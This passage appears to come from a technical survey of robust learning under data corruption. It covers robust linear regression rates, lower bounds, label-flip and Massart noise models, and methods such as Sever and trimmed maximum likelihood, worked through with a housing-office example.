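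The starting distance D drops out of the final error. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance one, and w lies at distance v from w*. A step with the exact gradient would land on w*, so the new distance is simply the error in the estimated gradient. The genuine gradients have a variance of σ² + 2v² in their worst direction, which makes the new distance about

√(ε(σ² + 2v²))

if all constants are one. With σ = 1, ε = 1% and a start 1,000 away from the truth, the distance falls to 141, 20, 2.8, 0.41, 0.12 and then 0.10. From a start at distance 1 it reaches 0.10 in two steps. D affects only the number of steps, which grows with its logarithm.

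The squared loss makes this possible, because its gradient grows in proportion to the distance from w*. Without such curvature, convexity guarantees only that the excess risk is at most the gradient error times the remaining distance. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) uses robust gradients to derive a general regression guarantee that depends on the radius of the permitted set, and calls this approach "not necessarily optimal".

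A final prediction error of σ√ε is also larger than Gao's σε. It gives an excess risk of σ²ε, which stays below the clean-data risk of σ²d/n only while there are fewer than d false records. With 100 features, that limit is 100 false records, whether the office has 10,000 lettings or a million. For regression depth, the limit is 1,000 false records with 10,000 lettings and 10,000 with a million.

### From √ε to ε for Gaussian inputs

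A variance check cannot detect false gradients that are only moderately large. If the clean inputs are Gaussian, the method can also check how many gradients lie far out in each direction. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, use this additional check to reach a prediction error of order σε log(1/ε) in polynomial time.

The basic method assumes uncorrelated features with variance one, so the average of yx over clean data is exactly w*. The method estimates that average robustly. Clean values of yx have a spread of about √(σ² + ‖w*‖²), and the most extreme fraction ε of them lie at least about log(1/ε) times that spread from the average. False records can go undetected at that distance but not much beyond it, so they shift the estimate by about ε log(1/ε) · √(σ² + ‖w*‖²).

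This error grows with the length of w*, which is the distance between w* and the starting estimate of zero. Subtracting the fitted predictions from the labels and estimating again reduces the error, because the remaining weight vector is much shorter. If ε = 1%, σ = 1, w* has length 1,000 and constants are again set to one, successive passes have errors of about 46, 2.1, 0.11 and 0.046.

Each pass could use fresh data, but then the sample size would grow with log ‖w*‖. If the passes reuse the same records, the current weights may depend on them. Suppose the error in w points along one genuine input of length √d. That record's gradient then has length about d and adds about d² to the sum of squares, so diluting it would take a sample of about d² records. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore set aside records with large misses during a pass, and restore them afterwards because more of them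 may be genuine than false. With this change, about d/ε² examples are enough.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found a shorter procedure that reaches the same error. They run the four steps above until the error is near σ√ε, then subtract the fitted predictions from the labels of the unused records and make a single robust correction. Their proof covers any inputs and noise with tails as thin as a Gaussian's, but still assumes that the features are uncorrelated and have variance one.

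### When extreme inputs are more common

Real inputs often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and bounding their covariance is not enough under strong contamination. Bakshi and Prasad prove this in *Robust Linear Regression* (2020), even for the case where the clean points lie exactly on a line.

They assume instead that the k-th moment of the inputs, for some even k of at least 4, is at most a constant times its natural scale in every direction. For example, a feature that is zero for 99% of flats and plus or minus 10 for the rest has variance one but a fourth moment of 100, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of the same variance. Under their assumption the best possible excess squared risk is of order

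σ²ε^(2 − 2/k)

when the label noise is independent of the inputs, and σ²ε^(2 − 4/k) when it may depend on them. They prove matching lower bounds for both.

A rough calculation explains the exponents. With k bounded moments, a share ε of the genuine inputs can reach size ε^(−1/k), which is 3.2 for k = 4 and ε = 1%. False records can imitate these inputs with misses of ordinary size σ and pull with force ε · 3.2σ = 0.032σ, whose square is 0.001σ². If genuine noise can also be 3.2 times larger at extreme inputs, the false records can imitate that too, and the square rises to 0.01σ².

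Bakshi and Prasad reach these rates in polynomial time for any fixed k using sum-of-squares, a technique that turns polynomial inequalities into very large convex programs. The sample size is d log d raised to a power of order k, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, even a power of 4 would require about 45 billion examples.

### Why the condition number enters

The guarantees for fast methods depend on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs, while the rates of Gao and of Bakshi and Prasad do not. Adil and colleagues trace this dependence to the way robust gradient descent measures its error. If a feature has variance 0.1 and its weight is off by 1, the true gradient is only 0.1. The robust mean can be off by about √ε times the distance to w*, which is also 0.1 at 1% corruption, so the estimated gradient may not point in a useful direction. Ruling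 this out requires κ√ε to be small, and the prediction error is then of order σκ√ε.

The argument above ignores that a wrong weight on a low-variance feature also does less harm to the predictions. Jambulapati, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Regression Revisited*, measure the error through the predictions from the start. Their method alternates between fitting least squares to the retained records and filtering out records that inflate the second moment of the gradients. It needs only εκ to be small and has error σ√(κε). They also reduce the running time of robust gradient descent from proportional to κ to proportional to √κ, without changing its error of σκ√ε.

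The guarantee of the smaller error required about d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ examples, and Jambulapati and colleagues asked whether the d² was necessary. Adil and colleagues showed that it is not when the inputs are Gaussian. They improved the analysis of the same algorithm and proved that d/ε⁴ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

The filter works only if the genuine gradients are well behaved for every direction u in which the weights might be wrong. Checking a grid of directions is enough, but the number of grid points is exponential in d. The earlier analysis allowed each point to fail with probability about e^(−n/d), so n had to be near d² to make the total failure probability negligible. Adil and colleagues first exclude the few examples with an unusually large u·x. They then split each input into a part along u and a part at right angles to it. For Gaussian inputs rescaled to equal variances,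 these parts are independent. This lowers the failure probability at each point to about e^(−n), apart from factors of ε, so n near d is enough.

The table sets d = 100, ε = 1% and σ = 1, with all constants and omitted logarithms set to one.

| Method | Running time | Prediction error | Examples needed | Added risk, κ = 1 | Added risk, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Exponential | σε | d/ε² = 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
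| Diakonikolas and colleagues, known covariance | Polynomial | σε log(1/ε) | d/ε² = 1 million | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, unknown covariance | Polynomial | σε log(1/ε) | d²/ε² = 100 million | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Bakshi and Prasad, k = 4 | Polynomial | σε^(3/4) | A power of d | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | Near-linear | σκ√ε | d/ε = 10,000 | 0.01 | No guarantee |
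| Jambulapati and colleagues | Near-linear | σ√(κε) | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ = 20 billion | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Adil and colleagues | Near-linear | σ√(κε) | d/ε⁴ = 10 billion | 0.01 | 0.1 |

An office with 10,000 lettings has enough data for only one of these sample sizes. The theorems give sufficient sample sizes, and the algorithms may well work with less data. The d/ε⁴ of Adil and colleagues is smaller than d²/ε² only when d exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 features at 1% corruption. With fewer features, anyone who has enough data for their theorem also has enough to estimate the covariance and remove κ from the problem.

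Adil and colleagues describe a method whose prediction error is of order σ√ε for any κ. It uses half the records to estimate the covariance robustly, to within 10% in every direction. It then rescales the inputs of the other half so that all directions have nearly equal variance, runs a fast robust method on that half, and converts the weights back to the original scale. The first half needs no labels because it is used only to estimate the covariance.

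### Impossible, or only hard to compute?

The floor of σε is statistical, so unlimited computing power would not lower it. With enough computing power, though, Gao's method closes the gap between σε and σ√(κε) using about d/ε² examples. The method takes exponential time, and researchers have evidence, but no proof, that no fast method can do the same.

The evidence concerns restricted families of algorithms. A statistical query algorithm uses approximate averages of chosen functions, called queries, instead of individual records. A more precise average corresponds to a larger sample. Most known robust methods work this way. For Gaussian inputs with unknown covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that any such algorithm with an error well below √ε needs either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that each would take about d² examples. Adil and colleagues extended this result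 to errors well below σ√(κε) when εκ is small, which suggests that their algorithm achieves the lowest error possible for a fast method with a sample size near d.

Their bound on the sample size per query is of order d²/(√κ · e^(O(1/ε))). If the constant in the exponent is one, the exponential factor is about 10⁴³ at ε = 1%, and the bound is meaningful only when d exceeds roughly 10²¹. Adil and colleagues say that it is meaningful when ε is at least of order 1/log d. The bound therefore shows how difficulty grows in very high dimensions, but it does not rule out a better method for 1% corruption and a realistic number of features.

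The other lower bound shows why it matters that εκ is small. Suppose the genuine inputs have variance 1/κ in one hidden direction and variance one in all others, and the labels depend only on the hidden direction. The adversary gives the false inputs a large variance in that direction and reverses their relationship with the labels. With ε = 1% and κ = 1,000, the genuine variance there is 0.001 and the false variance is about 100, so the mixture has variance one. The genuine and false covariances with the label also cancel. All averages, variances and covariances then match those of pure noise, in which inputs and labels are unrelated. The adversary can achieve this match if and only if εκ is at least 1 − ε.

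Adil and colleagues prove that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data cannot tell this mixture from noise with far fewer than

min(dε²κ², ε²d²)

examples, up to logarithmic factors. With a million features, ε = 1% and κ = 1,000, that is 100 million examples. With 100 features, ε²d² equals 1 and the bound presents no obstacle. Many researchers take failure of low-degree tests as a sign that every efficient algorithm would fail, and Adil and colleagues state the hardness of this problem as a conjecture. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can succeed with about dε²κ² examples when κ is at most √d.

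Computational limits also appear when only the labels are corrupted, but at a lower error. In a model where extreme inputs help the learner, *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* finds that statistical query algorithms with polynomial sample sizes cannot achieve an error below a constant times σε, which Huber-type methods already reach. When the inputs are corrupted as well, the barrier appears to be at √ε for samples much smaller than d².

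### Staying at the starting point

When εκ is not small and data are limited, Adil and colleagues know of no efficient method that provably beats an estimator that always predicts zero. That estimator ignores the data, so no adversary can affect it, and its prediction error is the size of the true predictions. If the office starts from last year's weights instead, the equivalent is to keep those weights, which gives an excess risk of D² when the features are uncorrelated and have variance one.

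Where the robust guarantees end, keeping last year's weights is therefore a fallback, and its excess risk depends on D. The excess risk is 1 when D = 1, but at most 0.01 if those weights are within 0.1 of the truth, which matches the figure for fast methods in the table at κ = 1. Keeping the old weights is at least as good as a guarantee of σ√(κε) when their predictions are already that close to the truth. For features with unequal variances, the relevant distance counts each weight error in proportion to its effect on predictions, so a large error on a nearly constant feature adds little excess risk.

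### Corruption of single features

Strong contamination treats each record as either wholly genuine or wholly false, but a faulty sensor may spoil one feature and leave the rest of the record intact. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, let an adversary alter each feature, and the label, in up to a share η of the records. The affected records can differ from feature to feature, so with d features, up to a share ηd of the records may contain some false input.

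They compare three estimators for uncorrelated Gaussian features:

- Treat every record with a false entry as wholly false and use a standard robust method. The error is of order ηdσ, provided ηd is below about one half.
- Estimate each weight separately, as a robust average of y times that feature. The error is of order η√d · √(‖w*‖² + σ²).
- Answer zero, with error ‖w*‖.

With d = 100, σ = 1 and η = 0.1%, these errors are about 0.1, 0.014 and 1 if w* has length 1, and about 0.1, 1 and 100 if it has length 100. At η = 1%, every record could contain a false entry, so the first method has no guarantee. The second has an error of 0.14 if w* has length 1 and 10 if it has length 100.

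The best of the three is optimal up to constants across almost the whole range, so over much of that range no method can avoid an error that grows with ‖w*‖. With corrupted inputs, the earlier remedy of subtracting the fitted predictions from the labels and starting again can raise the share of false labels from η to ηd, because each prediction uses all the features and one false entry makes the new label false. Subtracting the predictions of last year's weights has the same problem. Once η exceeds a constant times 1/√d, no method beats the zero estimator by more than a constant factor.

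The lower bounds hold even if the adversary leaves every label unchanged and only erases input entries, and the learner can see which entries are missing.

### Sources of unequal quality

Corruption may also vary between records. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, assume that record i is false with a known probability λᵢ. Their simplest method picks a threshold t, discards every record with λᵢ above t, and treats the rest as if all had corruption rate t. With N(t) records left and σ = 1, the excess squared risk is of order

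d/N(t) + t²,

and the best t makes this as small as possible.

Suppose the housing office has 10,000 lettings from its own files, with a 1% chance of error, and could add 90,000 from a website. With 100 features, using only its own files gives 0.01 + 0.0001, or about 0.010. If 20% of the website's records are false, using everything gives 0.001 + 0.04 = 0.041, so the office should leave the website's records out. If only 5% are false, using everything gives 0.0035, so the office should include them. The two options give the same result when about 9.5% of the website's records are false.

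The office only needs to estimate the rates to within a constant factor for the upper bound to hold. For regression, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a lower bound that is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √d, which is 10 in this example. A method that gives the poorer records less weight might therefore do better than one that discards them. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose such methods but have not yet proved that they improve the rate.

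## What is known for logistic regression and other classifiers?

The housing office may also want a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether someone will rent a flat within a month. The label is then +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w·x. Its classification error is the share of fresh, clean examples for which it predicts the wrong sign.

The classification error is hard to minimise because it jumps as the weights change, so training minimises a convex loss instead, usually the logistic loss or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x). Both are Lipschitz, so the earlier bounds of order εGD + GD/√n hold for the excess logistic or hinge loss, whereas the office cares about the excess classification error, which is the model's error minus the lowest error of any linear rule.

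### A small excess loss can hide many errors

Suppose 90% of inputs are x = 1, the other 10% are x = −20, and every label is +1. Any positive weight classifies 90% of the examples correctly. But the logistic loss is smallest near w = −0.06, because the loss on the inputs at −20 rises steeply as w increases. This weight has no excess logistic loss but misclassifies 90% of the examples, so its excess classification error is 0.8.

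A classifier can also have a high logistic loss without making any mistakes. If x and y always equal 1, a weight of 0.01 classifies every example correctly, but its logistic loss is 0.69, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

The two measures are more closely related when the logistic model is correct, meaning that the true probability of a positive label is q = 1/(1 + exp(−w*·x)). Let q̂ be the fitted probability. The excess logistic loss at x is then at least 2(q − q̂)², by Pinsker's inequality. If the fit picks the less likely class, 1/2 lies between q and q̂, and the mistake adds |2q − 1| to the error, which is at most 2|q − q̂|. Averaging over inputs gives

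excess classification error ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss).

The square root makes this guarantee weak. For 1% corruption with G = D = 1, the earlier bound on excess logistic loss is 0.02, which still allows an excess classification error of 0.2.

### Random flips shrink the signal by 1 − 2p

Suppose each label flips with probability p < 1/2, independently of everything else. If the average clean label at input x is m(x), the average noisy label is

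(1 − p)m(x) − p·m(x) = (1 − 2p)m(x).

In large samples, least squares depends on the labels only through the average of yx, so flips multiply the fitted weights by 1 − 2p. The direction of the weights stays the same, and so does every predicted sign. (The noise term in Hu and colleagues' bound grew by 1/(1 − 2p) for the same reason.)

The flips reduce precision. They shrink the signal, but the labels are still +1 and −1 and vary around the fit at least as much as before. When the features explain little of the label, n noisy examples estimate the direction about as precisely as n(1 − 2p)² clean ones. For 10,000 lettings, that is 6,400 at p = 10% and 400 at p = 40%. The loss is greater when the features explain most of the label, because the labels then had little noise before the flips.

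The argument holds only if both classes have the same flip rate. If positive labels flip with probability p₊ and negative labels with probability p₋, the average noisy label is (1 − p₊ − p₋)m(x) + p₋ − p₊. Suppose the office records 30% of its quick lettings as slow and makes no other mistakes. A flat with a 60% chance of a quick letting has m = 0.2, but its average noisy label is −0.16, so the model puts it in the wrong class.

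Natarajan and others proposed a remedy in 2013, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) restates. For a score t = w·x and a noisy label y, replace the loss ℓ(t, y) with

((1 − p₋ᵧ)ℓ(t, y) − pᵧℓ(t, −y))/(1 − p₊ − p₋),

where pᵧ is the flip rate of class y. Averaged over the flips, this corrected loss equals the clean loss. With equal rates, for example, the average is ((1 − p)² − p²)ℓ(t, y)/(1 − 2p), which is ℓ(t, y), because the terms in ℓ(t, −y) cancel.

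For the logistic loss with equal rates, the corrected loss simplifies to

log(1 + exp(−z)) − pz/(1 − 2p), where z = yt.

This loss is still convex. Its steepest slope is (1 − p)/(1 − 2p), compared with 1 for the ordinary logistic loss, so the sampling bound GD/√n grows by a factor of 1.125 at p = 10% and 3 at p = 40%.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes that a corrected loss can be negative. In the logistic case, it can fall without limit as the weights grow. This happens whenever some direction misclassifies less than a share p of the noisy labels, counting each record in proportion to the size of its score. Training therefore needs a penalty or a limit on the distance from w0. It also needs the flip rates, a requirement that *Peer Loss Functions* describes as the bottleneck in practice.

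The classification error needs no such correction when both classes have the same flip rate p. A rule with clean error e has noisy error p + (1 − 2p)e, so the same rules minimise both. Equivalently, *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that the corrected version of this loss is the original, rescaled and shifted. The difficulty with random flips therefore comes from the convex loss used in place of the error.

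### How random flips defeat the logistic loss

*Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) studies boosting, which builds a classifier by adjusting one weight at a time to reduce a convex loss. Its theorem covers every loss φ(y w·x), including the logistic loss, for which φ is convex, has a continuous slope, never increases, slopes downwards at zero and tends to zero for large correct scores. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a distribution on three inputs that a linear rule separates perfectly, but on which the weights that minimise the noisy loss have an error of 1/2 on clean labels.

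The following version uses the logistic loss and 10% flips. All clean labels are +1, and the weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly.

| Input | Share | Logistic score, 10% flips | Least-squares score, no flips | Least-squares score, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 2.45 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| (0.02, 0.10) | 25% | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| (0.02, −0.02) | 50% | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

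Without label flips, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow in a direction that separates the data. With flips, a tenth of the records at (1, 0) have the label −1, so a very high score there would raise the loss, and the first weight stays near 2.5. The first feature then adds only about 0.05 to the scores of the other inputs. But the logistic loss at each input is smallest at a score of 2.2, the log odds of a label that is right 90% of the time. Raising the second weight by one adds 0.10 to the score of the second input and subtracts only 0.02 from the score of the third. Raising it keeps lowering the total loss until the third input, which makes up half of the data, is misclassified.

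This result is compatible with the 1 − 2p argument because, as the table also shows, label flips don't change the direction of the least-squares fit, but on these inputs that direction is wrong even with clean labels.

Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, make a similar criticism of the "unhinged" loss, 1 − y w·x. Under random label flips, its expected value is a linear function of its clean value with slope 1 − 2p. The loss is therefore robust in the sense that flips don't change its minimiser under any limit on the length of the weights. However, they give three separable inputs on which that minimiser misclassifies half the clean data.

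The corrected logistic loss avoids the negative result because it does not tend to zero for large correct scores. It equals the clean loss on average, so on the three inputs above it favours weights that separate the data. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, give another convex loss that works. It charges (1 − λ)|w·x| for a mistake and gives back λ|w·x| for a correct answer. If the fitted rule disagrees with a share e(x) of the noisy labels at x, the average loss there is

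(e(x) − λ)|w·x|.

With λ = p, the expected loss at an input x is zero if the rule matches the clean label and (1 − 2p)|w·x| if it doesn't. Setting λ slightly above p and adding a little noise to the inputs ensures that neither zero weights nor scores near zero can minimise the loss. If the inputs have length at most 1 and lie at least γ from the true boundary, about 1/(a²γ⁴) examples are enough to bring the error on noisy labels to within a of p, up to logarithmic factors.

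A richer model can also solve the problem. If each of the three inputs had its own weight, the logistic fit would give them all a score of 2.2 and classify them correctly. *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) attributes the negative result to linear separators, not to the loss or the algorithm. The problem remains for anyone who has to use a linear model.

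Regularisation does not solve the problem in general either, since the 2010 result also covers boosting with early stopping or with a limit on the sum of the absolute weights. It does help in the three-input example, because the first gradient step from zero goes in the direction (0.265, 0.015), which classifies every input correctly.

### When a few flipped labels help

Random label flips can improve a logistic fit on separable data. Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal probability and y = x. The clean logistic loss has no minimum, because a larger weight always lowers it. If 1% of the labels flip, the best weight is log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, and its excess logistic loss on clean data is 0.01. If 10% flip, the best weight is 2.2 and the excess loss is 0.105. The classification error on clean data is zero in both cases.

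Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, show that flips act as a penalty. Averaged over the flips, the noisy training loss is

(1 − 2p) × (clean training loss + (2p/(1 − 2p)) × R(w)),

where R(w) is the average loss if coin flips replaced all the labels. Large weights make confident predictions, which are costly when labels are random, so R(w) grows in proportion to the length of w. For w0 = 0, the flips therefore penalise distance from the starting point.

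For inputs with Gaussian-like tails that do not concentrate near any hyperplane through the origin, Lee and Barber prove an excess logistic loss of order

√p + √(d log n/(pn)).

The first term is the bias from the flips, and the second is the sampling error, which falls as p rises because the weights have length at most of order 1/√p. The bound is smallest when p is of order √(d log n/n), where it is of order (d log n/n)^(1/4). This applies even if the unpenalised loss has no minimum. If it has one, a smaller p, or p = 0, may be better.

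In Lee and Barber's simulation with 50 features, flipping a small share of the labels substantially reduced the test loss with 400 examples but made no noticeable difference with 2,000. The theorem does not predict the best share for the smaller sample. With all constants set to one, its formula gives p = 0.87, but p must be below 1/2. Lee and Barber leave open whether flipping labels also reduces the classification error. An explicit penalty would also limit the weights, without corrupting any labels.

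### Flip rates that vary from example to example

Clerks probably misfile unusual flats more often than ordinary ones. The Massart noise model allows for such variation. The label at input x flips with an unknown probability η(x), which never exceeds a known ceiling η < 1/2. Equivalently, an adversary controls each label with probability η and can choose whether to flip it. Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient algorithm could learn even simple rules under such noise. Until 2019, no known efficient algorithm guaranteed an error of at most 49% for every input distribution, even with a noise ceiling of 1%.

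Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos solved that problem. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, works for any distribution of inputs, and has an error of at most η + a on noisy labels for any chosen a > 0. It again uses the loss with average (e(x) − λ)|w·x|, now with λ slightly above η. The true rule has e(x) = η(x) < λ everywhere, so its average loss is negative, and so is the minimiser's. The minimiser's average e(x), weighted by |w·x|, is therefore below λ, so for some threshold T, its error among inputs with |w·x| ≥ T is also below λ. The algorithm classifies those inputs, sets them aside and repeats on the rest. The result is a list of linear rules, each for its own region, instead of a single linear classifier.

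This guarantee can be far from the best possible error. Suppose the flip rate is 20% for 1% of flats and zero for the rest. The true rule disagrees with 0.2% of the noisy labels, but the algorithm only guarantees an error of about 20%. Polynomially many examples contain enough information to get close to 0.2%, so the obstacle is computational.

Minimising one convex loss over all the data does not work in this model. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos prove that for every decreasing convex loss there is a distribution with margin γ on which the minimiser misclassifies at least a fraction min(η/(8γ), 1/2) of the data. With η = 10% and γ = 0.025, this bound is half the data. When every label is equally likely to be flipped, tuning the loss to the flip rate works because the average effect of the noise on each label is known. When rates vary and the loss is tuned to the maximum rate, each correctly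 classified input lowers the expected loss by (λ − η(x))|w·x|, so large scores on inputs with reliable labels can offset mistakes elsewhere.

They also show that repeating the threshold procedure with a different convex loss cannot bring the error below order η. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) gives evidence that the barrier is more general by proving hardness for the statistical query algorithms described earlier.

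Learning is easier under assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) reviews polynomial-time algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the best linear rule when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) studies the harder case of Gaussian inputs with flip rates up to 1/2, where some labels may carry no information.

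### The floor under adversarial corruption

Kearns and Li's work on malicious noise gives a limit that no classifier can beat. Suppose one input has probability e, and two possible true rules differ only there. The adversary adds false records at that input with the opposite label. They make up a fraction ε of the data, and the genuine records there make up (1 − ε)e. If these two shares are equal, the data look the same under both rules, and any guess at that input is wrong under one of them. This happens when

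e = ε/(1 − ε).

At ε = 1%, any method therefore has a classification error of 1.01% with probability at least one half under one of the two rules. Neither a larger sample nor a better starting point lowers this bound. An adversary who replaces chosen records can do the same to an input that occurs with probability 2ε, which raises the bound to 2%.

For arbitrary inputs, computational limits are again much more severe than information-theoretic ones. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos note that when an adversary may flip any small constant fraction of the labels, doing even slightly better than guessing is known to be computationally intractable. The efficient methods below all require assumptions about the clean data.

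### Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) starts with an ordinary fit. It computes every record's gradient at the fitted weights, subtracts the average gradient, and finds the direction in which the results vary most. It then removes some of the records with extreme gradients in that direction, refits the model, and repeats the process until the variation is small enough. Robust gradient descent applies a similar filter at every step rather than after each complete fit.

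The guarantee depends on the spread s of the genuine gradients, meaning their largest standard deviation in any direction at any permitted weights. (The paper writes σ for this, but it is not the label noise.) If the permitted weights form a region of radius r and the loss is convex, the excess loss is of order

s·r·√ε.

If the clean loss also has curvature of at least μ, the excess loss is of order s²ε/μ and the radius drops out.

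The first bound has the same order in ε as the lower bound that Gao and colleagues proved for the case where only the mean square of the gradients is bounded. It improves on the direct bound of order εGD when there are many features, because G grows with the length of the whole input and s does not. For a loss with slope at most 1 and d uncorrelated features of variance one, G is about √d and s is at most about 1. With constants set to one, ε = 1% and D = r = 1, both bounds are 0.1 at d = 100. At d = 10,000, the direct bound rises to 1 while Sever's stays at 0.1. Sever also tolerates corrupted gradients of any length.

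For the hinge and logistic losses, the paper removes the need to know r by assuming that few inputs lie close to any hyperplane and limiting the weights to length ε^(−1/4). Shortening the best weights to this length adds little loss except on inputs near the boundary, which make up about ε^(1/4) of the total. With r = ε^(−1/4), the corruption term √ε·r is also ε^(1/4), so the total excess hinge loss is of that order. The logistic bound has an extra factor of √log(1/ε).

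If the constants are set to one, the logistic bound at 1% corruption is 0.68. A model with all weights set to zero has a logistic loss of 0.69 on any data, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this level of corruption.

The method did better in experiments than one would expect from that figure. On the Enron collection of emails, a support vector machine trained on clean data misclassified 3% of test emails. When 1% of the training emails were planted, Sever's worst error over the attacks tried was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences. With 3% planted, one attack raised Sever's error to 13.5%. The model had initially classified some planted emails correctly, so their gradients under the hinge loss were zero and the filter missed them. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the attacks that had caused trouble.

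### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, analyse the older and simpler idea of training the model on the records it fits best. When only labels are false, their algorithm first drops the share ε of records with the largest labels in absolute value. It then alternates between selecting the share 1 − 2ε of all records that are most likely under the current weights and refitting the weights to those records, until the likelihood barely improves.

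Each step is manageable on its own, but the joint problem is not convex, so the algorithm may miss the best solution. Awasthi and colleagues prove that it still ends near a stationary point, and that every stationary point is close to the true weights. Trimming keeps a false label only if that label is about as likely as the genuine ones, which limits how far it can shift the estimated weights.

They assume that the clean labels follow the model and that the inputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The table gives the order of the distance between the fitted and true weights when the features are uncorrelated with variance one and n is of order d/ε². The last column sets σ and all constants to one.

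| Model | Distance from the true weights | Value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Gaussian noise | σε log(1/ε) | 0.046 |
| Logistic regression | ε log(1/ε) | 0.046 |
| Number of successes in m trials | ε√(log(m/ε) log(1/ε)/m) | 0.0065 for m = 100 |
| Poisson regression (counts with mean exp(w·x)) | ε exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 |

Earlier analyses of trimming for linear regression with Gaussian noise mostly gave an error of order σ, however few labels were false.

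The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so a weight error of 0.046 adds at most 0.046²/8, or about 0.0003, to the logistic loss, far below Sever's 0.68. But Sever makes no assumption about how the labels depend on the inputs, and it allows inputs with much heavier tails.

The linear bound does not depend on the length of w*. For logistic and Poisson regression, the theorem treats that length as a constant, which hides how the error depends on it in logistic regression. With one Gaussian feature, the curvature of the clean logistic loss is 0.25 at w = 0 but only about 0.0013 at w = 10, where most labels are nearly certain. The same gradient error from corrupted data therefore moves the weight much further at w = 10 than at w = 0. A long w* makes the problem harder even if training starts close to it.

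If the inputs may also be corrupted, Awasthi and colleagues filter out abnormal inputs before running the same algorithm. The rates stay the same, but the filter requires the covariance of the clean inputs.

### Adding a ridge term

Jambulapati and colleagues, whose regression method appeared earlier, also cover convex losses whose slope and second derivative are at most 1, such as the logistic loss. They add a ridge term (λ/2)‖w‖² and run an accelerated form of robust gradient descent. If the inputs have variance at most V in every direction and λ is at most V, Jambulapati and colleagues get within a distance of order

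√(Vε)/λ

of the weights that minimise the penalised clean loss. They need only about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, but λ must be well above V√ε.

Neither σ nor D appears in this bound. Jambulapati and colleagues say they study penalised problems partly to avoid an error that grows with the initial search radius. But D still matters when the result is compared with w*, because the penalty can add as much as λD²/2 to the excess loss. With V = 1, ε = 1% and λ = 0.5, the fitted weights are within about 0.2 of the penalised optimum, while the penalty can add as much as 0.25 to the excess loss if D = 1 and 6.25 if D = 5. Lowering λ to 0.1 would reduce this addition, but the theorem gives no guarantee at that value.

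The hinge loss has a corner, so its second derivative is not bounded. For such losses, the method replaces the expected loss F(w) with a smoothed version, the smallest value of F(v) + ‖w − v‖²/(2τ) over all v. For inputs of variance at most one, this lowers the loss by at most τ/2. The distance bound becomes √(ε/τ)/λ when τλ is at most 1, and τλ must be well above √ε. At 1% corruption, √ε is 0.1, so the smoothing parameter τ and the penalty λ cannot both be small.

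### Models that are not monotone

A single-index model has the form y = f(w*·x) + noise, where f is a known curve. Unlike in the models above, f can both rise and fall. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (Das, Chatterjee and Batra, May 2026) presents a robust method for a broad class of such curves. The class includes z², which arises in X-ray imaging, and the GELU and Swish functions used in neural networks.

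The squared loss is then no longer convex, except when f is a straight line, so the starting point can now affect which solution gradient descent reaches. Das and colleagues show that the loss is convex within a certain distance of w*, and that this distance doesn't depend on the number of features. To find a starting point in this region, they use an outlier-resistant method to estimate the main direction of a matrix built from the data. This estimate has an error of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.32 at 1% corruption with constants of one. Robust gradient descent then reduces the error to order σ√ε, or 0.1 for σ = 1.

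The theorem holds under strong contamination. The sample size is nearly linear in d, and the running time is nearly linear in nd, the size of the data. The theorem assumes uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and a w* of length 1, so it does not show how the error changes with the length of w*. Although f may be a logistic curve, the noise must have the same variance at every input. Yes-or-no labels violate this condition because their variance depends on the probability of a yes.

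### The guarantees side by side

| Result | What it bounds | Order of the bound | Role of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sever, convex loss | Excess loss | s·r·√ε | Grows with the permitted radius r |
| Sever, curvature μ | Excess loss | s²ε/μ | None, if s is fixed |
| Sever, logistic loss | Excess loss | ε^(1/4)·√log(1/ε) | None, if few inputs lie near any hyperplane |
| Awasthi and colleagues, logistic regression | Distance from w* | ε log(1/ε) | Length of w* treated as a constant |
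| Jambulapati and colleagues, ridge term λ | Distance from the penalised optimum | √(Vε)/λ | Penalty adds up to λD²/2 to the excess loss |
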